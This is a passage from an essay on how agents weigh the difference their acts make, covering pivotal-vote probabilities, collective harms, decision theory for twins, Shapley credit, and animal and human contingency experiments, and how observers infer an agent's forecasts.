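One volunteer is enough to protect a barn, but a village needs a majority to build a levee. Suppose the farmer supports the levee, 100 other people will vote, and a tie defeats the proposal. Her vote is pivotal, meaning that the result would be different without it, only if exactly 50 of the others vote yes. If each votes yes with probability v, independently of the rest, the chance of this is:

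C(100, 50) × v⁵⁰ × (1 − v)⁵⁰

C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 people from 100. The farmer has an 8.0 percent chance of being pivotal at 50 percent support and a 4.8 percent chance at 55 percent.

If the levee is worth 200 dollars to her and voting takes 10 dollars' worth of her time, she should vote at 50 percent support, because her vote is then worth about 16 dollars. At 55 percent support, her vote is worth a little under 10 dollars, so she should stay at home. If she also cares about her neighbours, and the levee is worth 200 dollars to each of the 101 voters, her vote is worth about 970 dollars even at 55 percent.

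The chance shrinks as the electorate grows. With 10,000 other voters, it is about 0.8 percent if support is at 50 percent, but about one in 800 billion trillion if support is at 55 percent. Taken literally, that second figure would make voting pointless in almost any election that isn't perfectly balanced.

Taking it literally would also be a mistake, because nobody knows the level of support that precisely. If the farmer thinks support could be anywhere between 45 and 65 percent, with every level equally likely, her best estimate is still 55 percent, but her chance of being pivotal among 10,000 others is about one in 2,000. Nearly all of that chance comes from cases where support is very close to 50 percent.

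The tiny figure came from treating each vote as uninformative about the others. Stalnaker warns against a similar mistake about players who choose separately. The farmer's neighbours don't influence each other in the voting booth, but if the first ten she asks all oppose the levee, she should expect less support from the rest.

### Acts that seem too small to matter

Many outcomes depend on so many people that each can say her own act makes no difference. Derek Parfit discussed this argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that turns up the current very slightly for each of a thousand victims. Together they cause agony, but no victim can feel the effect of any single press, so each torturer says that he has made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

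Parfit thought the torturers act very wrongly. He suggested that an effect can be real even if nobody notices it, so each torturer may harm each of a thousand people by a tiny amount. He also argued that even if an act harms nobody by itself, it may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

Simple arithmetic supports the first suggestion. Let f(k) be the harm done when k people act. If N people act, the total harm is the sum of the steps:

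f(N) − f(0) = [f(1) − f(0)] + [f(2) − f(1)] + ... + [f(N) − f(N − 1)]

If each additional act made no difference to the harm, all the acts together would do no harm. So if the group does harm, at least one additional act must make a difference. This doesn't show that every act does, but it refutes the claim that none could.

Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gives the example of a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25, so only one purchase in 25 triggers an order. If a shopper doesn't know whether hers will be that one, the expected effect of her purchase is 1/25 × 25 = 1 extra chicken ordered. Like a voter in a close election, she has a small chance of making a large difference.

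Critics replied that real supply chains are less regular. A shop that throws away ten unsold chickens every night may order the same number whether or not a particular shopper buys one. But if 25,000 fewer purchases would mean 25,000 fewer chickens, each purchase must account for one chicken on average. A shopper can expect her own purchase to have less effect only if she knows something that sets it apart from the others. People sometimes do know such things, as when someone filling sandbags knows that the village already has 300 more than its levee needs, so another won't help.

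Kagan's account works when there is a definite point at which one more act triggers a change. Julia Nefsky, in a reply also from 2011, argued that some harms have no such point. A thousand grains of sand make a heap and one grain doesn't, but it seems wrong to infer that a particular grain turned the others into a heap. If "worse pain" is vague in the same way, f(k) may have no exact values to add up.

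In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky proposed a different reason to act. An act can help bring about a result even if the result doesn't depend on it, as long as the act could be part of the cause and, at the time of acting, the result might still fail because there are too few acts of that kind. A villager who brings a sandbag to an unfinished levee is helping, even if no single bag determines whether the levee holds, but a bag brought after the levee is finished is superfluous.

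If Nefsky is right, an agent can have a reason to act without believing that her act would make a difference, so one premise of the argument for two forecasts is false. But the villager still has to think about a future in which too few people bring bags. A critic may ask why she should bother if her own bag would not make that future any less likely. For physical quantities such as water levels, a better answer than Nefsky's is that each bag holds back a little water or has some chance of being the one that makes the difference. Nefsky's proposal is more useful for vague harms such as pain, which are the hard cases.

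### Two prisoners who reason alike

An agent may face somebody who reasons exactly as she does. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent and her psychological twin, who both know that they will reason in the same way. They sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

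A causal decision theorist takes her twin's choice as fixed. Defecting then gets her 1,000 dollars more whatever the twin does, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each gets 1,000 dollars.

An evidential decision theorist treats her own choice as news about her twin's. If the twins make the same choice with probability m, her values are:

Cooperate: 1,000,000m

Defect: 1,000m + 1,001,000(1 − m)

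Cooperating is better if m is above 50.05 percent. This is the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem because the two problems have the same structure, as David Lewis showed in 1979. The twin's choice corresponds to the prediction.

A functional decision theorist also cooperates, but for a different reason. She regards her decision as the output of a mathematical function that she and her twin both compute, and asks which output would have the best result. If the function outputs "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets a million, whereas if it outputs "defect", both defect and she gets a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the twins' decisions "subjunctive dependence" and compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both calculators work properly, both will show 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, although neither influences the other.

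The functional and evidential answers differ if a correlation has some other source, as with the farmer who doesn't notice her aching knee. On the evidential view she should leave her bags in the shed, but on the functional view, as on the causal one, she should lay them, because the clouds do not compute her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even a causal decision theorist, who would gladly commit to taking one box if asked before the prediction, wouldn't make a similar commitment in a case like the farmer's.

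The weak point of functional decision theory is the idea of two agents computing the same function. Suppose two farmers face the twins' choice. One works out expected values, and the other follows a rule of thumb that gives the same answer nine times out of ten. It's unclear whether the second farmer's answer would have been different if the first farmer's had been. An evidential decision theorist needs to know only how often their answers match, but a functional decision theorist has to decide whether the farmers compute the same function, and Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with calculators gives no method for deciding this.

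Cooperation can also make sense to a causal decision theorist if she suspects that others can detect her intentions. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, in *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), study players who have beliefs about what others would do if they themselves switched strategy. Suppose both prisoners intend to cooperate, but each thinks that if she decided to defect, her face might reveal it before the other had chosen. If the chance of this is e, and the other would then defect too, defecting is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000e, which is less than the million from cooperating if e is more than 0.1 percent. Her action forecast includes her opponent's response, just as the forecast of Stackelberg's leader includes the rival's response.

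Shared reasoning matters in elections too. Suppose ten of the other 100 voters in the village support the levee and reason exactly as the farmer does, while the remaining 90 each have a 55 percent chance of voting yes. A functional decision theorist compares a future in which all eleven vote with one in which all eleven stay home. The chance that their votes turn defeat into victory is about 18 percent, compared with a few percent for a single vote.

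All three kinds of theorist compare a future in which the agent cooperates with one in which she defects, but they disagree about whether the twin's choice may differ between the two futures.

### Sharing out the credit

After the storm, the village may want to know how much credit each person deserves. Suppose a floodgate takes two people to close, and the farmer and her neighbour close it together, saving the village 2,000 dollars. If either had been absent, the gate would have stayed open, so each made a difference of 2,000 dollars. Those differences add up to 4,000 dollars, twice what the village saved. If one person could have closed the gate alone and both turned up, each made a difference of zero, although the village still saved 2,000 dollars.

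Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total in 1953. A person's Shapley value is the average amount she adds when the participants join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. These values always add up to the total. At the two-person gate, the first person to join adds nothing and the second adds 2,000. At the one-person gate, these amounts are reversed. Each person therefore has a Shapley value of 1,000 at either gate.

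Shapley values are a poor guide to whether the farmer should go to the gate. Suppose the neighbour is certain to go, and the trip would cost the farmer 500 dollars. She should go if the gate needs two people, because her help is then worth 2,000 dollars, but stay at home if it needs only one, because her help is then worth nothing. Her Shapley value if she goes is 1,000 dollars in both cases, so if she compared it with the cost of the trip, she would go to the one-person gate and waste 500 dollars.

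Some people nevertheless recommend Shapley values for decisions, as in Nuño Sempere's 2019 EA Forum post *Shapley values: Better than counterfactuals*. The two-person gate shows why the idea is attractive. Suppose the trip costs each person 1,500 dollars and each is sure the other will go. Each expects to spend 1,500 to save the village 2,000, so both go and together spend 3,000 to save 2,000. If each had compared the 1,500 with a Shapley credit of 1,000, both would have stayed home and the village would have been 1,000 better off.

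The farmer and her neighbour made a mistake by deciding separately. If they had talked beforehand, they could have compared a future in which both go with one in which neither does, and seen that the gate wasn't worth 3,000. But if the neighbour has already spent his 1,500 and is standing at the gate, the farmer should spend hers, because the village will save 2,000 if she comes and nothing if she doesn't.

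## What experiments on animals and people show

Psychologists measure how much an act matters with a subtraction much like the farmer's. The contingency between an act and an outcome is the probability of the outcome after the act minus its probability without the act. For an act A and an outcome O:

contingency = P(O | A) − P(O | not A)

Suppose a hungry rat has a lever in its cage. On the first schedule, each second in which the rat presses brings a 5 percent chance of a food pellet, and no pellet ever comes without a press. The contingency is 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. On the second schedule, a press still brings a 5 percent chance, but so does every second without a press. The contingency is then 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. The table gives the average number of pellets per minute:

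| Seconds with a press, out of 60 | First schedule | Second schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 60 | 3 | 3 |

A rat that pressed every second would get three pellets a minute on both schedules and could never tell them apart. The chance of a pellet after a press is also the same on both, so a rat that predicted only what follows a press would have no reason to press less on the second. Only a rat that is somehow sensitive to what happens when it doesn't press will discover that it can get pellets on the second schedule without pressing.

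The experimenter sets the probability of the outcome both with and without a press, so the rat's contingency is the difference that pressing makes. Unlike the gap in the county's flood records, it has no confounder.

### Free water and free pellets

Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, trained 57 rats to press a lever for water. He set one probability of water for each second with a press and another for each second without one, so that both stayed the same however fast a rat pressed. All the rats began with a high positive contingency, in which water was much more likely if they pressed. He then moved them to a smaller positive contingency, to zero, or to a negative contingency, in which water was more likely if they did not press. The rats pressed less as the contingency fell.

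Psychologists call this procedure contingency degradation. An obvious objection is that free rewards might reduce pressing just because they make the rat less hungry and keep it away from the lever while it eats.

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine met this objection by using two acts that each earned a different food. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a version in which rats pressed for grain and chocolate pellets in separate daily sessions. A press always had a 1 in 20 chance of producing that session's kind of pellet. In both sessions, the experimenters also gave one kind for free, with a 1 in 20 chance in each second without a press. If chocolate was the free kind, pressing in the chocolate session did not improve the rat's chance of getting chocolate. In the grain session, the rat got just as much free chocolate but still had to press to get grain.

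Balleine and Dickinson reported in 1998 that rats mainly cut back on the act that earned the food they were now getting free. If free food merely filled the rats up or distracted them, they would press less in both sessions. A rat might still tire of one food, such as chocolate, so some experimenters measure pressing again later, in a session without food.

### Acts with a goal and acts from habit

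Dickinson and Balleine called an act goal-directed if it depends both on the contingency between the act and its outcome and on how much the animal currently wants that outcome. A habit depends on neither. When pressing a lever is a habit, the sight of the lever triggers the press because past rewards have strengthened the link between them.

To test the second condition, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for pellets, then makes it ill after it eats some, so that it no longer wants them. The rat then gets the lever back, but no pellets arrive, so it can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to something nasty. If it presses less than a rat that still likes pellets, it must be combining what it learned earlier about the lever with its new dislike. C. D. Adams found in 1982 that rats given 100 rewarded presses in training pressed less, but rats given 500 kept pressing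 for food they no longer wanted.

The same animal can press a lever out of habit in one situation and in pursuit of a goal in another. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which rats pressed under two signals. Pressing earned food in every period with the first signal, but in only half of the periods with the second. The periods without food kept pressing goal-directed under the second signal. Similarly, people report that they start thinking about their routines again when those routines stop working. Habits are harder to produce in people in the laboratory, though. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five attempts to create them through long training, all of which failed.

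A rat that passes the devaluation test has something like an action forecast, because it uses a link between pressing and pellets when no pellets are present. The degradation test concerns the baseline forecast, of what happens without pressing, but it is a weaker test because the rat spends many minutes on the new schedule and can adjust to it gradually.

### Where the brain keeps track

Researchers have used the same procedure to find which brain regions an animal needs to notice a change in contingency. *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning* reports an experiment on marmosets, which are small monkeys. A response had a 10 percent chance of producing juice in each second, and in some sessions the same juice also arrived in 5 percent of the seconds without a response. The contingency in those sessions was therefore 0.05, the same as on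 the rat's first schedule, although a marmoset that did nothing still got half as much juice as one that responded constantly. Healthy marmosets responded less in these sessions than when the free juice was a different flavour. Marmosets with damage to either of the two regions in the title, both at the front of the brain, did not show this difference.

A later marmoset experiment, *Controlling one's world* (2021), used drugs to switch off smaller regions for a short time. It confirmed the role of the anterior cingulate region and added the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. But switching off the front part of the orbitofrontal cortex made the animals more sensitive to the free juice, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result. Perhaps permanent damage affects more tissue, or affects learning about a contingency rather than acting on it. These experiments identify regions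 that an animal needs for the task, but they don't show whether those regions hold two forecasts or a summary that takes less computation.

### Dogs that did not jump

In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier published an experiment that seemed to show what happens to an animal that expects its acts to make no difference. They used 24 dogs in three groups of eight. Dogs in the first group received electric shocks in a harness and could stop each one by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the second group received shocks of matching length, but nothing they did had any effect. The third group received no shocks. A day later, every dog went into a box with a low barrier and had ten chances to escape a shock by jumping over it:

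| Earlier treatment | Average time to escape, out of 60 seconds | Dogs that failed at least 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shock they could stop | 27 | 0 of 8 |
| Shock they could not stop | 48 | 6 of 8 |
| No shock | 26 | 1 of 8 |

The first two groups had received the same amount of shock, so shock alone could not explain why only the second group gave up. Seligman and Maier proposed that these dogs had learned that their actions had no effect on when the shock ended. On this account, the dogs expected the same outcome whether or not they acted, and they kept expecting it in a box where their actions could end the shock. The result became known as learned helplessness.

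Nearly fifty years later, in 2016, the same two researchers concluded that their original account was backwards. They now held that passivity is the unlearned response to any long and painful event, and that animals learn that they have control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the mechanism. Prolonged shock strongly activates cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a part of the brainstem that releases the chemical messenger serotonin, and this makes the animal passive and fearful. If the animal finds a response that stops the shock, a circuit in the prefrontal cortex detects the control and inhibits those brainstem cells.

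The best evidence for the revision comes from rats. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* describes an experiment in which one group could stop shocks to the feet by turning a wheel, a second got identical shocks it could not control, and a third stayed in their home cages. When the experimenters switched off part of the prefrontal cortex in some rats, those rats still learned to turn the wheel, but afterwards they behaved as if they had never had control. In 2008, José Amat and colleagues instead stimulated the same region during shocks that rats could not stop, and those rats later escaped normally.

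The rats with the wheel make it harder to infer an animal's expectations from its behaviour. They acted on the contingency every time they turned the wheel, yet the circuit that registers control was inactive. The revision also removes what looked like good evidence for the thesis about choice. If the dogs had stopped trying because they expected the same outcome whether or not they jumped, they would have been reasoning correctly from a false belief. But the dogs' failure to jump is little evidence of what they expected if prolonged shock itself makes mammals passive.

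People seem to benefit from control too. According to *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas*, people who could control an unpleasant event showed weaker responses to it in those areas. This finding concerns how a stressor affects people who can control it, and provides little evidence about how they decide what to do.

### Buttons and lights

Researchers can ask people directly how much difference they think an act makes. In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson did this with students who chose whether to press a button and then saw whether a light came on. According to the LessWrong post *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, students who were not depressed tended to overestimate their influence over the light, while depressed students judged it fairly accurately. Psychologists called this "depressive realism", and the idea that sadder people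 see the world more accurately became popular well outside psychology.

One explanation has nothing to do with realism. Suppose the light comes on in 75 percent of 40 rounds whether or not anybody presses, so the contingency is zero. Here is what two participants would see on average:

| | Presses 32 times | Presses 8 times |
|---|---|---|
| Light after a press | 24 | 6 |
| Light without a press | 6 | 24 |

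Both participants could work out that the light comes on three times in four whether or not they press. But the first sees the light follow a press 24 times, and can easily mistake so many coincidences for control. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* discusses evidence that depressed people press less often and so see fewer of these coincidences. Somebody who pressed in all 40 rounds would have no evidence about how often the light comes on without a press.

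The finding now looks doubtful. In a preregistered study, *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) repeated the task with 246 people recruited online and 134 undergraduates. Online participants with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control more than others did. Among the students, symptoms did not predict any particular bias. InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* notes a dispute over whether this was a direct replication of the 1979 study. The new study may therefore not settle what happened in the original, but it counts heavily against the general claim that depression makes people better judges of their own influence.

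### Marching with or without the others

The button task measures a person's belief about their own act. Two field experiments instead changed what participants believed about other people, then recorded what the participants did.

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, studied the democracy march held in Hong Kong every 1 July. A week before the 2016 march, they asked university students whether they planned to go, how many of the other participants they thought were planning to go, and how many they thought would turn up. Accurate guesses earned a small bonus. About 17 percent of the students were planning to march. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two thirds of the students this figure and asked everybody again how many would turn up.

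Of the 1,234 students who completed the study, 873 had guessed that fewer than 17 percent were planning to go, and 361 had guessed more. The numbers of marchers follow from the percentages that Cantoni and colleagues report:

| | Had guessed too low | Had guessed too high |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the figure on expected turnout | +4.5 points | −9.5 points |
| Marched, not told the figure | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |
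| Marched, told the figure | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students were less likely to march if they came to expect a larger crowd, and more likely if they came to expect a smaller one. Many theories of protest predict the opposite, on the grounds that a large crowd is safer and more exciting.

The result rests on only 37 marchers. Even so, the pattern among students who had guessed too high is hard to attribute to chance. If the figure had no effect, there would be less than a 1 percent chance that at most one of the 19 marchers among them came from the smaller, uninformed group. The evidence is weaker for the fall among those who had guessed too low, which is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

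The students also reported their own attendance two weeks afterwards. To check their honesty, the researchers compared answers to direct questions with answers given through a method that hides what any one person said. Students were equally open about wanting independence for Hong Kong either way, but many concealed their support for political violence when asked directly. Attending a peaceful march was probably safe enough to admit. The figure also does not seem to have worked by advertising the movement, since that should have made students who had guessed low more eager to go.

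Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons why people might be more likely to march when they expect a smaller crowd. A student may think that one more marcher matters less to the outcome once enough people have come. Students also thought a government crackdown more likely at a larger march, which would make going riskier. And for students who want to show others their commitment, attending a small march is a stronger sign of it. Each reason can change how going compares with staying at home, so we can't tell from the experiment which one the students had in mind.

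Learning the true share of participants who planned to march also made some forecasts less accurate. People who had guessed low at first expected about 6 percent of participants to march. Those who learned the true share raised their turnout estimate to about 13 percent, but only 3 percent marched.

Cantoni and colleagues do not expect the same result everywhere. Hong Kong's marches were part of a long movement in a partly free city, and in a single uprising against a dictator the fear of being alone might matter most. People may also keep marching for reasons that have little to do with whether they expect to succeed. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) used payments to get a random group of Hong Kong students to one protest. These students were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political beliefs and preferences had not changed.

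### Voters and close elections

A vote is more likely to decide the outcome in a close race. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, tested whether people are more likely to vote when they think a race is close. Before the 2010 US elections for governor, they asked voters how close the race would be, showed them a poll showing either a close race or a comfortable lead, and asked again. The voters revised their beliefs toward the poll, though they overestimated the chance of a very close result both before and after seeing it. Their turnout did not change. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little relationship between the polls people saw and whether they voted. Gerber and colleagues warn that the strength of this evidence depends on assumptions about how much the polls changed people's beliefs.

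People who cared only about what difference their vote makes might have behaved in the same way, so this result doesn't show that voters ignore that difference. Suppose five million others will vote, and a poll narrows a voter's estimate of support from between 45 and 55 percent to between 49 and 51, with every level in the range equally likely. Her chance of casting the deciding vote rises from about 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 100,000. If the right governor is worth 200 dollars to her, the value of her vote rises from 0.04 cents to 0.2 cents, and she should stay at home either way. If she counts a benefit of 200 dollars to each of the five million, or one billion dollars in total, the value of her vote rises from about 2,000 dollars to 10,000, and she should vote either way. The poll would change the decision only of somebody who values the outcome at some amount between 200 dollars and one billion.

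Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, did find that such messages raised turnout in their own experiment. They object that some earlier experiments compared messages about closeness with messages about something else, so other differences in wording could have affected the results. The evidence that behaviour follows the difference an act makes is therefore mixed for voting, and weaker than the evidence from rats.

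### Following the difference without two forecasts

Even the rats may not have had two forecasts. Imagine a rat that keeps a running average of the pellets it gets per second. When a press pays better than this average, the rat becomes a little more inclined to press, and when a press pays worse, a little less. (This is a simple case of model-free learning, which stores how well acts have paid without any picture of what they lead to.)

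If this rat presses half the time on the first schedule, its average is 0.025 pellets per second. Pressing brings 0.05, which is better than the average, so the rat presses more. Once free pellets arrive, the average rises to 0.05 and pressing is no better than average, so even a slight dislike of the effort will make the rat press less. It responds to degradation as Hammond's rats did, but it doesn't predict what would happen if it left the lever alone. Its average, like the insurer's estimate for the farmer's barn, mixes the results of acting with the results of not acting.

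People can also understand the difference their actions make and not act on it. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, participants could press a space bar to win 25 pence at a time, in twelve two-minute blocks. After each block, they judged how far their pressing had caused the wins. When money also came without pressing, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder could recognise that their presses achieved little and still press too much. So an experimenter can't infer people's forecasts from their pressing, or the reverse.

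A better test would change the value of what happens without the act, and give the animal no chance to learn from the result. Suppose a rat earns pellets by pressing a lever and gets sugar water by leaving it alone. In a different cage, the experimenter makes the rat ill after it drinks sugar water, then returns it to the lever but gives neither reward. If the rat has a baseline forecast, it expects something it now dislikes when it doesn't press, so it should press more than before from the start. A rat with the running average should start at its old rate, because no press has had a better or worse result in the meantime. A second group, made ill after eating a food that never appears near the lever, would show how much of any change was due to the illness alone.

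Experimenters can change people's expectations by telling them something instead of giving them new experience. The Hong Kong students changed their behaviour after reading one number, with no new experience of marching. A running average of past rewards can't explain that change, so they were using a forecast. But the number of other marchers affects what a student can expect both from going and from staying at home, so the experiment doesn't show whether the students considered both. To find out, researchers could ask each student how likely the march is to succeed, and how they expect to fare themselves, if they go and if they don't. They could then give some students news that improves only the prospects of going, others news that improves only the prospects of staying at home, and a third group news that improves both equally. Students who choose by the difference between the two prospects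 should become more likely to march after the first kind of news, less likely after the second, and neither after the third.

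## What a model of an agent must contain

Suppose a new dam upstream has cut the flood risk at the farmer's unprotected barn from 30 percent to 3 percent, but she hasn't heard about it. She will stack her sandbags because she still expects a 30 percent risk without them and a 10 percent risk with them. An engineer who knows about the dam and assumes she will do what is best for her will wrongly predict that she leaves them in the shed. To predict her choice, he needs her two forecasts, even though his own are more accurate.

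He learns little about either forecast by watching her stack the bags. They cost 500 dollars and a flood costs 10,000, so he can infer that she thinks they cut the risk by more than 5 percentage points. If the price of bags varies from storm to storm and she stops buying them when it passes 2,000 dollars, he can infer that she expects a cut of 20 points. But she would make the same choices whether she expected the bags to cut the risk from 30 percent to 10 or from 50 percent to 30, because anything common to both options cancels when she compares them. He could learn which risk she expects without bags from how much she would pay for full flood insurance if she had none. She would pay up to 3,000 dollars if she expected a 30 percent risk, and up to 5,000 if she expected 50 percent.

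### Two models that fit the same behaviour

Bellot and colleagues worked out how far an observer can recover an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Their agent has a causal model of its world and makes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched the agent. The observer also knows these results, and wants to predict what the agent will do when something changes.

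One example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, such as an injection and a pill. Forty percent of patients have good blood pressure. All of these recover with the injection, and half recover with the pill. Of the other 60 percent, one in three recovers with either treatment. Overall, 60 percent of patients recover with the injection and 40 percent with the pill, so the system gives the injection.

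Now suppose every patient also takes a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. To predict which treatment the system will prefer, the observer has to know what it expects to happen to the 60 percent whose blood pressure the drug changes, and the records don't cover that. The injection could cure anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of patients, and the pill anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit all the records but lead to opposite choices:

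| | Cured by the injection | Cured by the pill |
|---|---|---|
| In the records | 60% | 40% |
| With the second drug, according to one model | 80% | 20% |
| With the second drug, according to the other model | 40% | 80% |

The observer could better predict the agent's choice if the new situation resembled the old one. Suppose 90 percent of patients had good blood pressure to begin with, and recovered at the same rates as before. With the second drug, the injection would then cure at least 90 percent and the pill at most 55 percent, so a system with an accurate model must prefer the injection. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision in this way, and show that watching the agent in several environments helps. An observer who knows that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, cannot rule out any decision.

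The predictions become weaker if the agent is not ideal. In the original example, the system may think the injection is anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than the pill to 80 points better. If its probabilities can differ slightly from the recorded ones, the range in one calculation widens to between 55 points worse and 88 points better. If the system has its own idea of health, and the observer doesn't know how this relates to the hospital's, the observer can learn nothing from its behaviour about which treatment it would prefer.

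Beliefs about individual patients are harder to infer. In the earlier example of a doctor with 100 patients, a quarter recover untreated and half recover with drug A. An observer can conclude only that a doctor who knows these figures thinks the drug harms between 0 and 25 percent of patients. Beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer. Suppose an agent considers a decision fair if the patient would have fared equally well if they were of another sex or race. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can never tell from the agent's behaviour whether it believes its decisions are fair in this sense.

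### Choosing by stored values

An agent might not have two forecasts for an observer to recover. In reinforcement learning, many agents store only how good each action is. The standard definitions start from a policy, which gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The value of an action is the total reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

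Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...

Here s is the state, a is the action, r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of the state, V(s), is the average of these action values, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each action. The advantage of an action is the gap between the two:

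A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the farmer's policy is to stack bags half the time, move goods to the loft a quarter of the time, and do nothing a quarter of the time. The value of her state is then (0.5 × −1,500) + (0.25 × −1,800) + (0.25 × −3,000) = −1,950.

| | Value of the action | Advantage | Gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack the bags | −1,500 | +450 | +1,500 |
| Move goods to the loft | −1,800 | +150 | +1,200 |
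| Do nothing | −3,000 | −1,050 | 0 |

The last two columns rank the actions in the same order, with the same gaps between them. But the state value, like the insurer's estimate, includes what the agent itself is likely to do, so it is not a baseline forecast. If the farmer always stacked her bags, the value of her state would be −1,500 and stacking them would have an advantage of zero, even though it would still leave her 1,500 better off than doing nothing.

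A model-free learner keeps an estimate of each action's value and adjusts it after each result. If it expects −1,000 from stacking bags, and on a dry night loses only the 500 spent on the bags, it might move its estimate a tenth of the way toward −500, to −950. It doesn't represent the river or the barn, but it keeps separate estimates for acting and for doing nothing, unlike the imaginary rat with a single running average of its pellets. It can therefore compare acting with not acting, as the narrower form of the thesis requires.

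A model-free learner is slow to adapt when its circumstances change. Suppose the farmer sells most of her hay, so that a flood would cost only 2,000. She can work out at once that stacking bags now has an expected value of −500 − (0.1 × 2,000) = −700 and doing nothing has −600, so she leaves the bags in the shed. A model-free learner still has −1,500 and −3,000 in memory and will go on stacking bags until enough new results have changed those numbers, just as Adams's well-trained rats went on pressing for food they no longer wanted.

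Such a learner can still be said to choose. The farmer has a good reason to stack her bags even if she knows only how much they benefit her on average, and the learner's stored values contain that information. But those values become outdated as soon as the losses from a flood shrink, and the learner can't detect that they are outdated.

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, argue that an agent in a complex environment needs more than a stored list of what to do in each situation. A commuter deciding whether to walk or take the bus would need an entry for every combination of weather, delays and goals. To choose well in unfamiliar conditions, she has to know how each condition changes the value of each option, such as that rain makes walking worse. Adlam and colleagues conclude that she needs a model of the world. Their argument shows that an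 agent needs values that carry over to new situations, but it doesn't show that the agent needs forecasts, because a model-free learner can learn that rain lowers the value of walking without predicting that the commuter's books will get wet.

### When an agent must have learned a model

Adlam and colleagues cite two theorems about the models agents must have. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that any system, however built or trained, must in effect have an accurate predictive model if it can carry out long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments.

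An agent's choices between bets can reveal such a model. Suppose the agent can bet that a sandbagged barn will flood at most k times in the next 100 storms, or bet that it will flood more than k times, for the same prize. If the risk is 10 percent per storm, the agent should bet on "more than k" when k is 9 or less, and on "at most k" when k is 10 or more. For an unprotected barn with a 30 percent risk, it should switch at 30. An agent that chooses the better bet every time has, in effect, both an action forecast and a baseline forecast, even if nobody can find the numbers 10 and 30 in its program.

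Neither theorem applies to a learner that has only ever tried to keep flood costs down in one valley, because it doesn't have to handle many goals or many environments. It needs to learn only that bags are better than no bags. The theorems also concern what information an agent's behaviour contains. They don't show that the agent consults a forecast when it chooses, which is the subject of the thesis about choice.

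The 2024 theorem is consistent with the medical example, in which two different models fit everything the observer has seen, because that observer has watched the system in only one environment. If the observer could also see which treatment the system gives to patients on the second drug, and knew that it always chose well, the observer could rule out at least one of the two models.

### Learning only what the actions change

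Chen and colleagues built the Counterfactual Quotient Model, a learner that falls between storing values and forecasting whole futures. It predicts how each action's results differ from the average over all actions. Two predictions count as equivalent if adding the same thing to every action's future turns one into the other.

To see how this works, take the farmer who will also lose her 5,000 dollars' worth of wheat whatever she does:

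| | Wheat lost | Flood losses | Spent on bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the barn | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Stack the bags | 5,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Average of the two | 5,000 | 2,000 | 250 |
| Leave the barn, minus average | 0 | +1,000 | −250 |
| Stack the bags, minus average | 0 | −1,000 | +250 |

The model learns only the last two rows. It no longer includes the wheat or the size of the flood losses, but the farmer can still work out that stacking the bags saves her 2,000 and costs her 500.

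The rows are also still useful when her values change. If she has sold most of her hay, she can count each dollar of flood losses at a fifth of its old value. Relative to the average, leaving the barn now costs her 200 − 250 = −50 and stacking the bags costs −200 + 250 = +50, so leaving it is better by 100, the same answer she got from her full forecasts. An agent that knows how its acts change each thing it cares about can therefore respond immediately to a change in what it wants, without forecasting either future.

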